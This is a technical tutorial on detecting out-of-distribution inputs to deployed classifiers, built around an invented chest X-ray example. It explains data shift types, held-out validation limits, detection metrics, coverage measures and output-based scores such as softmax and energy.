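# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to deployed models with held-out validation data

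## What held-out data can and cannot show about new inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), and OOD detection is the task of recognising such inputs. Developers measure a model's accuracy before release on data they collected themselves, and that accuracy may not hold on other data. Most practical checks for OOD inputs start from held-out data, which are examples that developers collected with the training data but did not use to fit the model. These examples show how the model responds to ordinary inputs, and new inputs can be compared with them even when the correct answers for the new inputs are unknown.

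In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals to assign each image one of ten diagnoses. The developer keeps 999 other images from those hospitals as a calibration set, used only to turn scores into alarm thresholds. Once deployed, the classifier receives 500 new images a day. Later, a third hospital with a new scanner starts using it.

### Training, validation and test sets

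Developers usually split a dataset at random into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which candidate model to keep. They leave the test set untouched until those choices are final, then use it to measure accuracy. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that developers who return to the test set during development can end up with unrealistic estimates.

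Suppose the test set holds $n$ examples drawn independently from a distribution $P$. The share that the model $f$ gets right is an average of $n$ zero-or-one outcomes, and its expected value is

$$\text{acc}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)=y].$$

More examples reduce the noise around this quantity. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, derives a noise margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average strays from its expectation. The margin is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 examples and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But $P$ stays the same as $n$ grows. Another million images from the two hospitals in the invented example would give a more precise estimate of accuracy at those hospitals, but accuracy at the third would remain as uncertain as before.

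A random split makes this easy to overlook, because the training and test sets share the same peculiarities of the collection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported a real case similar to the invented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

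Much of the higher figure came from a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one training system and 1.2% of those from the other, so a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate already reached 0.861 on the joint test set. Networks could also identify the hospital system from the X-ray almost perfectly. When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained model on each training system separately, its AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733. The 0.931 was a perfectly good estimate for that particular mixture of patients, and a poor guide to anything else. (The third system had just 39 pneumonia images, so its own figure is loose, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained on a single system showed no significant loss there.)

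Newer models show the same kind of gap. *NeuroPlast*, an evaluation of small medical image classifiers, includes a chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy was 97.9% within that cohort and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. In the external data, the model still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 59.4% of the healthy patients.

### How the new data can differ

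The standard terms for data shift depend on which part of the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ changes. The X-ray cases below are invented.

| Change | What moves | Case in the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed | The new scanner gives images with higher contrast, and each image still warrants the same diagnosis |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, while $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed | Pneumonia becomes three times as common in winter, but a pneumonia image looks as it always did |
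| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$ | Radiologists adopt a stricter definition of an enlarged heart, so the same image now has a different correct label |
| New class | $y$ falls outside the known set | A patient has a disease that is not among the ten diagnoses, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong |

Concept shift can leave $P(x)$ unchanged, in which case comparing unlabelled images cannot reveal it. Label shift alters $P(x)$, since $P(x)=\sum_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, but by changing the proportions of familiar images.

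The scanner case is more complicated than the table shows. Castro and colleagues treat the image as a measurement of an anatomy that nobody observes directly, which lets them separate a change of patients (population shift) from a change of equipment or protocol (acquisition shift). If only the patients change, a predictor that is valid in one place is valid in the other, provided the training data covered the range of patients. If the scanner changes, the predictor may not stay valid. For example, a scanner that blurs small lesions can give a sick patient and a healthy one nearly the same image, which changes $P(y \mid x)$. Both shifts can also occur together, as in their example of a model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly younger patients and then used with conventional scanners on patients with a different mix of ages.

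How useful a published OOD detection result is to a user depends on which kind of shift it covers, and the terms for these shifts vary between fields. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the focus of OOD detection research as "semantic (label) shift", meaning the appearance of new classes. Statisticians use "label shift" to mean changed class frequencies. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats detecting a bicycle that a system has never met before and detecting familiar objects at night as separate tasks. In the "full-spectrum" setting of the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), images of known classes under changed conditions count as in-distribution, so a detector is penalized for flagging them. A good score in that setting is no evidence that the detector would flag images from the third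 hospital's scanner.

### Unusual inputs, changed streams and lost accuracy

A hospital that asks for "shift detection" may want to know whether one image is unusual, whether the stream of images has changed, or whether the classifier has become less accurate. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Individual images can look unusual even when the stream has not changed. If the X-ray developer sets a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, the detector will flag an average of about 25 of the 500 images each day while the stream stays the same.

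The stream can also change while each image in it remains ordinary. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, took chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system and artificially altered the mix of patients. When they compared sets of 4,000 images, their most sensitive method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35. A check on single images would have had no basis for flagging an ordinary X-ray of a 25-year-old. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* uses image quality to create both this kind of shift and one in which the images themselves are unlike the reference data. In the first, the new stream contains only images of "adequate" quality, a grade already present in the reference data. In the second, it contains images of insufficient quality, which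 the reference data lacked.

A change in the input stream also does not imply lower accuracy. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from the one behind the reference data. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, with tumour in half the images in each batch, and expressed each batch's distance from the reference data as a multiple of the distance found among reference batches. By one measure, the Mahalanobis distance, the multiple was about 130 at one hospital and 270 at the other. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the second, where the shift was larger. Two hospitals are too few to establish a general relation between distance and accuracy, but they show that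 a large shift does not always make a classifier perform worse.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed shifts to separate the questions in their title, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* A chest X-ray network turns an image into an internal vector $h$ of 1,024 numbers, and a final layer computes the outputs as $Wh+b$. They added to every vector a displacement $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$, which cannot affect the outputs. A test on the internal vectors raised an alarm in all six of these experiments, and a test on the outputs raised an alarm in none. In two other networks, they shifted the outputs directly. The larger offsets made the predicted probabilities worse, and the test on the outputs detected them, but the test on the internal vectors did not raise an alarm at any offset. So an alarm on internal vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for worse predictions.

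Accuracy can fall even when the images stay the same, for example when radiologists change their definition of an enlarged heart. Only new labels can reveal such a drop. Whether the drop matters is a separate decision. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful once the model's running error exceeds its nominal error by more than a set tolerance.

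### A score, a sample of normal scores and a threshold

Nearly all detectors use a function $s(x)$ that gives each input a score, with higher values for more unusual inputs. A common choice is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. The developer scores held-out images to learn what values are normal and picks a threshold $t$, and the detector flags any input with $s(x)>t$. A conformal p-value makes the same comparison by ranking the new score among the held-out scores. The same approach applies to batches, where the score might be the distance between a day's images and a reference sample.

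To judge a detector one needs scores from both kinds of input. Take ten invented scores, five from ID images and five from OOD images:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

Suppose the detector flags every image that scores above 5. It flags one of the five ID images (score 8), so its **false-alarm rate** is 20%. It flags four of the five OOD images (scores 6, 7, 9 and 10), so its **detection rate** is 80%. Raising the threshold can only lower these rates or leave them unchanged.

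**AUROC** summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The five OOD scores and five ID scores form 25 pairs. The OOD score of 4 is higher than three ID scores, 6 and 7 are each higher than four, and 9 and 10 are each higher than all five. The OOD score is therefore higher in 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25 = 0.84.

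**FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must rise to 8. The detector then also accepts the OOD images at 4, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 3/5 = 60%. The name can mislead because, as Yang and colleagues explain, the convention treats normal inputs as the positive class. A "false positive" is therefore an OOD input that the detector missed, though an engineer would more naturally use the phrase for a false alarm. The same ten scores give an AUROC of 0.84, but the FPR95 is more worrying for anyone who can tolerate few false alarms.

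The false-alarm rate and detection rate do not depend on how many OOD inputs arrive, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 5 of the 500 daily X-rays are OOD, and the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. It will flag about 25 ordinary images and 4 OOD ones, so roughly six in seven alarms will be false.

### Why normal data leaves the detection rate open

Suppose the five ID scores and the threshold of 5 are the same as in the table, but the OOD images are of a different kind and score 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The false-alarm rate is still 20%, but the detection rate drops from 80% to zero and the AUROC drops from 0.84 to 9/25 = 0.36, which is worse than guessing. The held-out data is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

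A detector flags some region $R$ of the input space. Held-out data can estimate its false-alarm rate, $P_{\text{in}}(R)$, and more data improves the estimate as long as normal inputs keep coming from the same source. The detection rate is $P_{\text{out}}(R)$, and held-out data contains no information about $P_{\text{out}}$. If all the out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs fall outside $R$, the detector catches none of them. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant.

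Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several further impossibility theorems, but note that some of the conditions behind them may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that assuming ID and OOD inputs never overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite sample fits infinitely many borders between them. Detection does become learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ separates the two. A detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

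The size of that gap depends on the OOD inputs, so the developer has to get it from a source other than the held-out data. In the invented example, an X-ray of an unlisted lung disease may be closer to a pneumonia image in the training set than many pneumonia images are to one another. The 999 calibration images can't show whether it is, so the developer needs images of that disease to find out.

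## Checking how much of the expected use the held-out data covers

Held-out data cannot show what OOD inputs will look like, but a developer usually knows something about where people will use the model. Before any new input arrives, the developer can start comparing this with where the data came from. In the invented X-ray example, a list of the scanners at prospective customers' hospitals would have shown that the third hospital's scanner was missing from the data.

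### Writing down the intended conditions

Engineers in automated driving and aviation call a written description of the intended conditions an *operational design domain*. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe it in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* as an exhaustive list of the conditions in which a model will operate, with the expected proportion of each. For an autonomous aircraft like theirs, whose model finds runways in camera images during landing, the list might include location, weather, time of day and type of runway.

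*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), from a working group of rail, aerospace and automotive engineers, recommends that developers name the variables that describe the domain and make every training and test set traceable to them. An appendix lists such variables for railway signals seen from a train. Fog, rain and snow can each be strong, low or absent, the sun can be in front, behind or to the side, and the signal may be broken or carry graffiti. Once every held-out image is labelled with these values, the developer can count the images in each condition and see which have few or none.

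Cappi and colleagues accept that developers may over-represent difficult or critical situations in training data, but a test set that measures performance in use should contain each condition about as often as it will occur. They also ask developers to collect data with equipment as close as possible to the equipment in service, and to estimate the effect of any difference.

A condition can be present and still have too few images to support a conclusion. Cappi and colleagues give a bound that helps here. If $n$ test images come independently from the target distribution and the classifier gets a share $\hat p$ of them wrong, then with confidence of at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate $p$ satisfies

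$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Suppose 20 of the held-out X-rays in the invented example are portable images of children, and the classifier gets all 20 right. At 95% confidence, the bound limits the error rate on such images only to 30%. (The formula is loose, but an exact binomial calculation still gives 14%.)

Durand and colleagues set aside part of their data as a *certification set*, which a separate team holds and the developers never see. In their example, it has 3,488 real images from nine flights, compared with 23,442 real and 5,000 synthetic images for training and 4,067 for validation. Images from the same landing sequence never appear in both the training and certification sets, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the model fails on certification images, the separate team can describe the general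 features of the failures to the developers but does not give them the images for retraining.

This keeps the developers' choices from biasing the estimate, but the certification set covers nothing outside the written domain. Durand and colleagues train on every runway where they expect the aircraft to land, so good certification results are little evidence that the model will work on other runways. If the model performs too poorly, one of their remedies is to narrow the permitted use. In an illustrative run, they estimated a failure probability of $5.8\times10^{-3}$ against a requirement of $10^{-4}$ per approach, and suggested activating the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. A hospital could likewise restrict the X-ray classifier to scanners on its list.

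Some conditions also need more examples than others. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) describes driving scenes by nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. If $c(s)$ training scenes have the same set of patterns as scene $s$, and the developer considers $n$ enough, the scene's coverage is $\min(n, c(s))/n$. The paper multiplies this by one minus a complexity score, so that complicated scenes need more examples, and reports that the result correlates with the performance of a trained route planner. The count can overstate how varied the data is, though, because the scenes are snapshots at half-second intervals. A car that waits at an intersection for 30 seconds contributes about 60 of them.

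### The area of applicability

Counting works when a few categories describe the conditions. With several continuous variables, almost every combination is new, so a developer needs a measure of distance. *Predicting into Unknown Space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) introduces one for environmental maps, where a model trained on field samples makes predictions for unsampled places. It defines the *area of applicability* as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the data into folds and tests a model on each fold after training it on the others, so every example is held out once.

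The method has five steps:

1. Standardise each predictor by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model. Meyer and Pebesma measure importance by how much the squared error rises when they shuffle that predictor's values.
3. For a new point $k$, find the Euclidean distance $d_k$ to the nearest training point.
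4. Divide by $\bar d$, the average distance over all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, $\text{DI}_k = d_k/\bar d$.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, but measure the distance to the nearest training point *in a different fold*. Take a threshold from these values. A new point with a higher index is outside the area.

In Meyer and Pebesma's worked example, the new point is 2.46 from the nearest training point, and training points are 2.29 from each other on average, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. An exact copy of a training point would have an index of 0.

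The fifth step connects the area to the held-out data. Cross-validation measures the error at certain distances from the data used for fitting. It is reasonable to expect a similar error for new points at similar distances, but the error at greater distances has not been measured.

To choose the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks across Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. The tasks combined 81 response variables with four sample sizes from 25 to 100 points, and each combination had three random samples. They tried six quantiles of the training points' indices as the threshold. With the 0.95 quantile, the prediction error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. In one task with 50 sample points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

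The figure of 0.002 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meyer and Pebesma chose the 0.95 quantile because it closed the gap in these same simulations. The simulated responses were also clear functions of the predictors, so missing training data caused much of the error. They expect distance to be less closely related to error when the predictors explain the response poorly.

The threshold rule later changed. According to *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023), a paper on software that implements the method, the 2021 journal version sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training indices plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If these percentiles were 0.10 and 0.30, the threshold would be 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. The earlier rule, the 0.95 quantile, always puts about one training point in twenty outside the area. The later rule,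 also commonly used to mark outliers in box plots, excludes only points whose indices are well above most of the others, and may exclude none.

The choice of folds can change the area considerably. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed ten sample points around each of 50 locations. With random folds, nearly every point had a close neighbour in another fold, so the threshold was low and the area small. The cross-validation error was 0.021, and the true error inside the area was 0.024. When they left out whole clusters, the cross-validation error rose to 0.039 and the area became considerably larger, with a true error of 0.043 inside it. Each cross-validation error was close to the true error inside its own area, but it would be a mistake to quote the lower error from random folds for the larger area from cluster folds.

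Folds can also be chosen to imitate the intended use. In *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) map plant species richness in South America from clustered survey sites. They choose folds so that the distances between test and training sites resemble the distances from the rest of the continent to the nearest survey site. A model with 11 predictors had a root mean squared error of 24.16 with random folds and 33.34 with these matched folds. A model with five predictors was marginally worse with random folds (24.31) but better with matched folds (31.97). The smaller model had some advantage in the second comparison, since Meyer and colleagues had selected its predictors using matched folds.

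Distance to the nearest training point is a crude measure because one isolated point can make a whole region look familiar, so Meyer and colleagues also count how many training points lie nearby. Taking the logarithm of a predictor would leave a random forest's predictions unchanged but could greatly alter the area of applicability. For X-rays, distances between raw pixels mean little, so a developer would have to use recorded variables such as age and exposure, or a network's internal features, which nearest-neighbour scores also use. A high dissimilarity index shows that the developer has no measurement of the error for such inputs, not that the error is high.

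### Missing combinations

A held-out set can include every scanner and every age group and still have no children imaged on a portable scanner. Software testers look for gaps of this kind because a small number of interactions between components cause nearly all failures. They call a choice of values for $t$ factors at once a $t$-way combination. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compare datasets by *set-difference combinatorial coverage*:

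$$\text{SDCC}_t(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A_t \cap B_t|}{|A_t|}.$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the sets of $t$-way combinations that occur in datasets $A$ and $B$. The measure is the share of combinations in $A$ that are missing from $B$, so a higher value means that $B$ covers $A$ less well, despite the measure's name.

Suppose the source hospitals in the invented example have images of adults from fixed and portable scanners, but images of children only from fixed ones. The new hospital uses portable scanners for both age groups. Of its two combinations of age group and scanner type, the source data lack one, children on portable scanners, so the measure is 1/2. In the other direction, the new hospital lacks two of the three source combinations, adults and children on fixed scanners, so the measure is 2/3.

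Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, the average darkness in four bins, and the image's position in a space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They divided a two-dimensional view of that space into 25 regions, and counted pairs of values across the four factors ($t=2$).

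| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of upright combinations missing from rotated images | Share of rotated combinations missing from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Only the third column, which measures training conditions missing from the new data, rises steadily as accuracy falls. This is surprising because a developer would naturally worry about the conditions measured in the fourth column, which appear in the new data but not in the training data. The third column also depends on the amount of new data, since a small batch will lack many training combinations whatever it contains.

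The result also depends on the autoencoder factor. Without it, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a digit barely changes its darkness and does not open or close its loops.

Coverage was more useful for picking out difficult images. At 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images whose combinations all occurred in the upright data and 51% on images with at least one missing combination. But only 375 of the 10,000 images had a missing combination, so about 93% of the errors occurred on covered images. At 90 degrees, accuracy on covered images was just 21%, so coverage did not reliably indicate that the model would classify an image correctly. The method also needs labels, since the digit and loop factors come from the correct answer. It can help a developer audit a labelled test set, but this version cannot check unlabelled images in use.

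An audit can be worthwhile even when held-out accuracy looks excellent. In a further experiment, Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both scored 99% on held-out digits at 15 degrees. On digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network had 1,337 uncovered images and was about 73% accurate, while the second had 232 and was about 85% accurate. The second network was also trained on more images (12,000 versus 9,000), so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

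In 2019, Li and colleagues criticised coverage measures in *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*. According to Cody and colleagues, the paper argues that covering every possible combination is a poor goal, because most combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause errors, and few correspond to natural ones. Cody and colleagues add that, in early experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of errors.

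Cody and colleagues reply that their measure compares two real datasets and therefore does not involve the full set of possible combinations, which answers the first point. They also say their MNIST results falsify the second point, but that claim is too strong. Li and colleagues studied coverage of a network's internal units, whereas the MNIST study measured coverage of four hand-picked factors of the data. The MNIST correlation is also based on seven rotation angles of one dataset.

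In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) extended the work to six tabular datasets. They compared the training data with correctly classified test examples and then with misclassified ones, and nearly always found a difference in coverage. Part of this difference may come from size alone, because the misclassified group is usually smaller and so contains fewer of the training combinations. They also tried metric learning, which transforms the data to move different classes farther apart. The best of three such methods increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no significant change in five and reduced it in three, all on a dataset of rice grains. Because the measure's usefulness varies so much between datasets, a developer would need to test it on labelled data of the same kind before relying on it.

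### Estimating how much is still unseen

Even at the two source hospitals, some combinations missing from the held-out data will turn up in use. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives their total probability without identifying them. If $N_1$ combinations occur exactly once among the $n$ held-out examples, the estimate is $N_1/n$.

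Suppose the X-ray developer has 3,000 held-out images, including the 999 for calibration, and tags each with the patient's age band, sex, diagnosis and scanner. If 12 combinations occur exactly once, an estimated 12/3,000 = 0.4% of new images will have a combination that the held-out data lacks, or about two a day at 500 images a day.

This works because an image's combination is missing from the other 2,999 images only if it is one of the 12 combinations that occur once. A randomly chosen image therefore has a probability of 12/3,000 of being new to the rest, and the next image from the same source should have about the same probability of being new. If combination $c$ has probability $p_c$, the expected probability that the next image has an unseen combination after $n$ independent images is $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^n$, while the expected value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}$. The two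 are almost equal when $n$ is large.

The images have to be independent. If most patients have several X-rays, few combinations will occur only once, and the estimate will be too low for new patients. Counting each patient once avoids this.

This reasoning does not apply to the third hospital, because its images do not come from the same source as the 3,000. Its scanner is new, so the true share of images there with an unseen combination is 100%.

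### Holding out sites, periods and patient groups

A developer can test how a model might perform at a new hospital by holding out all the images from one existing hospital, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the held-out images. Holding out the most recent months tests how the model handles changes over time, and holding out an age group tests how it handles unfamiliar patients. *WILDS* (2021), a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, made such splits a standard part of research. In its tumour task, for example, the training and test images come from different hospitals, and in its wildlife task they come from different camera locations.

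Random splits hide differences between sites because every site appears in both the training and held-out data. For example, one model in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) adds a separate offset for each hospital. In ordinary cross-validation, the model can estimate this offset because the training folds always include some stays from the same hospital. For 626 stays in 20 excluded hospitals, it has no offset and uses only the coefficients that all hospitals share. A neural network can learn something similar unintentionally, as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues did when they used the hospital as a clue.

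Splitting by patient does not remove this problem. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines classifiers that recognise Parkinson's disease from the way people walk. The data included 98 participants from sites that contributed only one diagnostic group and 35 from a Seattle site that contributed both. The AUC fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the diagnoses across all participants, but it remained high when they shuffled only within each site, because the labels of the 98 participants could not change. Most of the apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the site. Within Seattle, the AUC was 0.668, with an interval that included chance.

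Recent studies differ on how much performance a model loses at a new site. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a clinical tool whose AUC was 0.74 in cross-validation and 0.73 on patients from other sites. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports a gap between internal and external performance whichever of four hospitals served as the external site. The researchers also used a generative model to score how much each patient differed from the development data, and prediction error rose with this score at every held-out hospital. Average performance at a new site can therefore combine results for familiar patients, which are about as good as before, with worse results for unfamiliar ones.

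How well accuracy at one held-out site predicts accuracy at the next depends on how much sites vary, and a few sites give only a rough estimate of that variation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a scenario with three centres that use different devices. Accuracy is 93.0% when the folds mix the centres and 76.7% when each centre is held out in turn, with individual results of 89%, 80% and 61%. If the centres were random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth would extend about 71 percentage points either side of the mean, which would rule out almost nothing. According to the guide, the exercise measures sensitivity to the three observed shifts and does not prove performance at a fourth centre.

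The hypothetical X-ray developer has data from two hospitals, so it can run only two rehearsals. Each uses roughly half the data for training, which could lower accuracy regardless of the change of hospital. A large drop would still be a useful warning, but a small one would reveal much less about the third hospital because neither rehearsal includes its scanner. A direct test of whether held-out sites predict performance at new ones would need to record the estimate first, then compare it with labelled results from several hospitals that joined later.

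### Changes that coverage cannot reveal

A concept shift, such as a stricter definition of an enlarged heart, can leave all the coverage measures above unchanged. Even the rehearsal with a held-out hospital will miss it if both source hospitals used the old definition.

A coverage measure also misses any factor that nobody recorded. If the X-ray developer had tagged images by age, sex and diagnosis but not by scanner, the third hospital could have appeared completely covered. This problem occurred with the MNIST digits, where the coverage measure without the autoencoder factor did not track the errors that rotation caused.

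Recording the factor may not be enough for a distance-based measure either. If every training image used the same exposure setting, the model could learn nothing from that variable, and its estimated importance would be zero. Exposure would then have no effect on the area of applicability, however different the setting was at the third hospital. Checking whether each recorded variable stays within its training range would catch this case, provided the developer keeps variables that didn't vary in training.

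## Scoring an input by the classifier's outputs and features

Even if nobody recorded which scanner took each X-ray, a new scanner may still show up in how the classifier responds to the images. The numbers in the network's internal vector $h(x)$ are the image's *features*. The last layer's outputs, $z = Wh(x)+b$, are the *logits*, one for each class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

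$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The most common detection scores use either the classifier's outputs (logits or probabilities) or its features, and a developer can add these scores to a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Scores from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the score based on the highest class probability, or *maximum softmax probability*:

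$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k.$$

With a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the highest class probability separated the test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The probabilities themselves can be very misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network for handwritten digits, the network's highest class probability averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually had even higher probabilities.

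The score works less well when many classes look alike. An ordinary photograph of a dog may split its probability among several similar breeds and so have a low maximum. To avoid this, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the highest logit instead, so that $s_{\text{logit}}(x)=-\max_k z_k$. For a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, this raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of the gain came from computer-generated blobs (0.72 to 0.98), while photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene improved only from 0.61 to 0.64. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the two scores performed almost equally well. The highest logit also suits classifiers that can assign several diagnoses to one image, where the probabilities don't have to sum to one.

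The *energy* score combines all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The sum is mostly determined by the largest logits, so the energy is close to the negative of the largest one. With ten classes, the two differ by at most $\log 10\approx 2.3$. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows how the energy relates to the softmax score: $\log\max_k p_k=\max_k z_k+s_{\text{energy}}(x)$. The highest softmax probability therefore depends on how far the top logit is above the others, but not on how large the logits are overall.

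Two invented images from a three-class version of the X-ray classifier show the difference:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 9, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Highest probability | 0.731 | 0.965 |
| Softmax score | 0.269 | 0.035 |
| Maximum-logit score | −10 | −4 |
| Energy score | −10.31 | −4.04 |

For image A, the energy is $-\log(e^{10}+e^9+e^1)=-10.31$. The softmax score ranks A as more unusual because its two highest logits are close, while the energy score ranks B as more unusual because all its logits are low. The energy score's ranking is better if A is an ordinary X-ray of a patient who is hard to diagnose and B shows an unlisted disease, but not if B is an ordinary image of a mild case.

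Liu and colleagues compared the scores on a CIFAR-10 network with six OOD datasets. The energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. They argue that the energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, since training tends to lower the energy of training images. But adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy while leaving its probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The loss alone does not determine the energy, so whether the energy tracks density depends on the network and how training went. For the same reason, a hospital that receives only probabilities from a vendor's software can't calculate the energy or the highest logit.

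Some methods modify the features before calculating an output score. ReAct (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) clips large activations by replacing each feature $h_i$ with $\min(h_i,c)$. The developer sets $c$ at a high percentile of the activations on ID images, such as the 90th. OOD inputs often produce a few very large activations that inflate the logits, so clipping tends to lower their logits more than those of ID inputs. For each input, ASH (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) sets a large share of the activations in a late layer to zero, such as the smallest 90%, and some versions then rescale the rest. Unlike ReAct, ASH doesn't require ID images, because the developer only has to choose the percentage to remove.

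Researchers continue to refine output scores. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rescale the logits without training data, which a developer may no longer have. They warn that many detection methods perform worse when moved to a different network architecture. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, add other high logits to the maximum and report a 6.73% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet, a large photo dataset.

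### Scores from the features

Output scores miss any change that leaves the logits the same, such as the displacements with $W\delta=0$ that Badea and colleagues constructed. A score based on the features can detect some of these changes.

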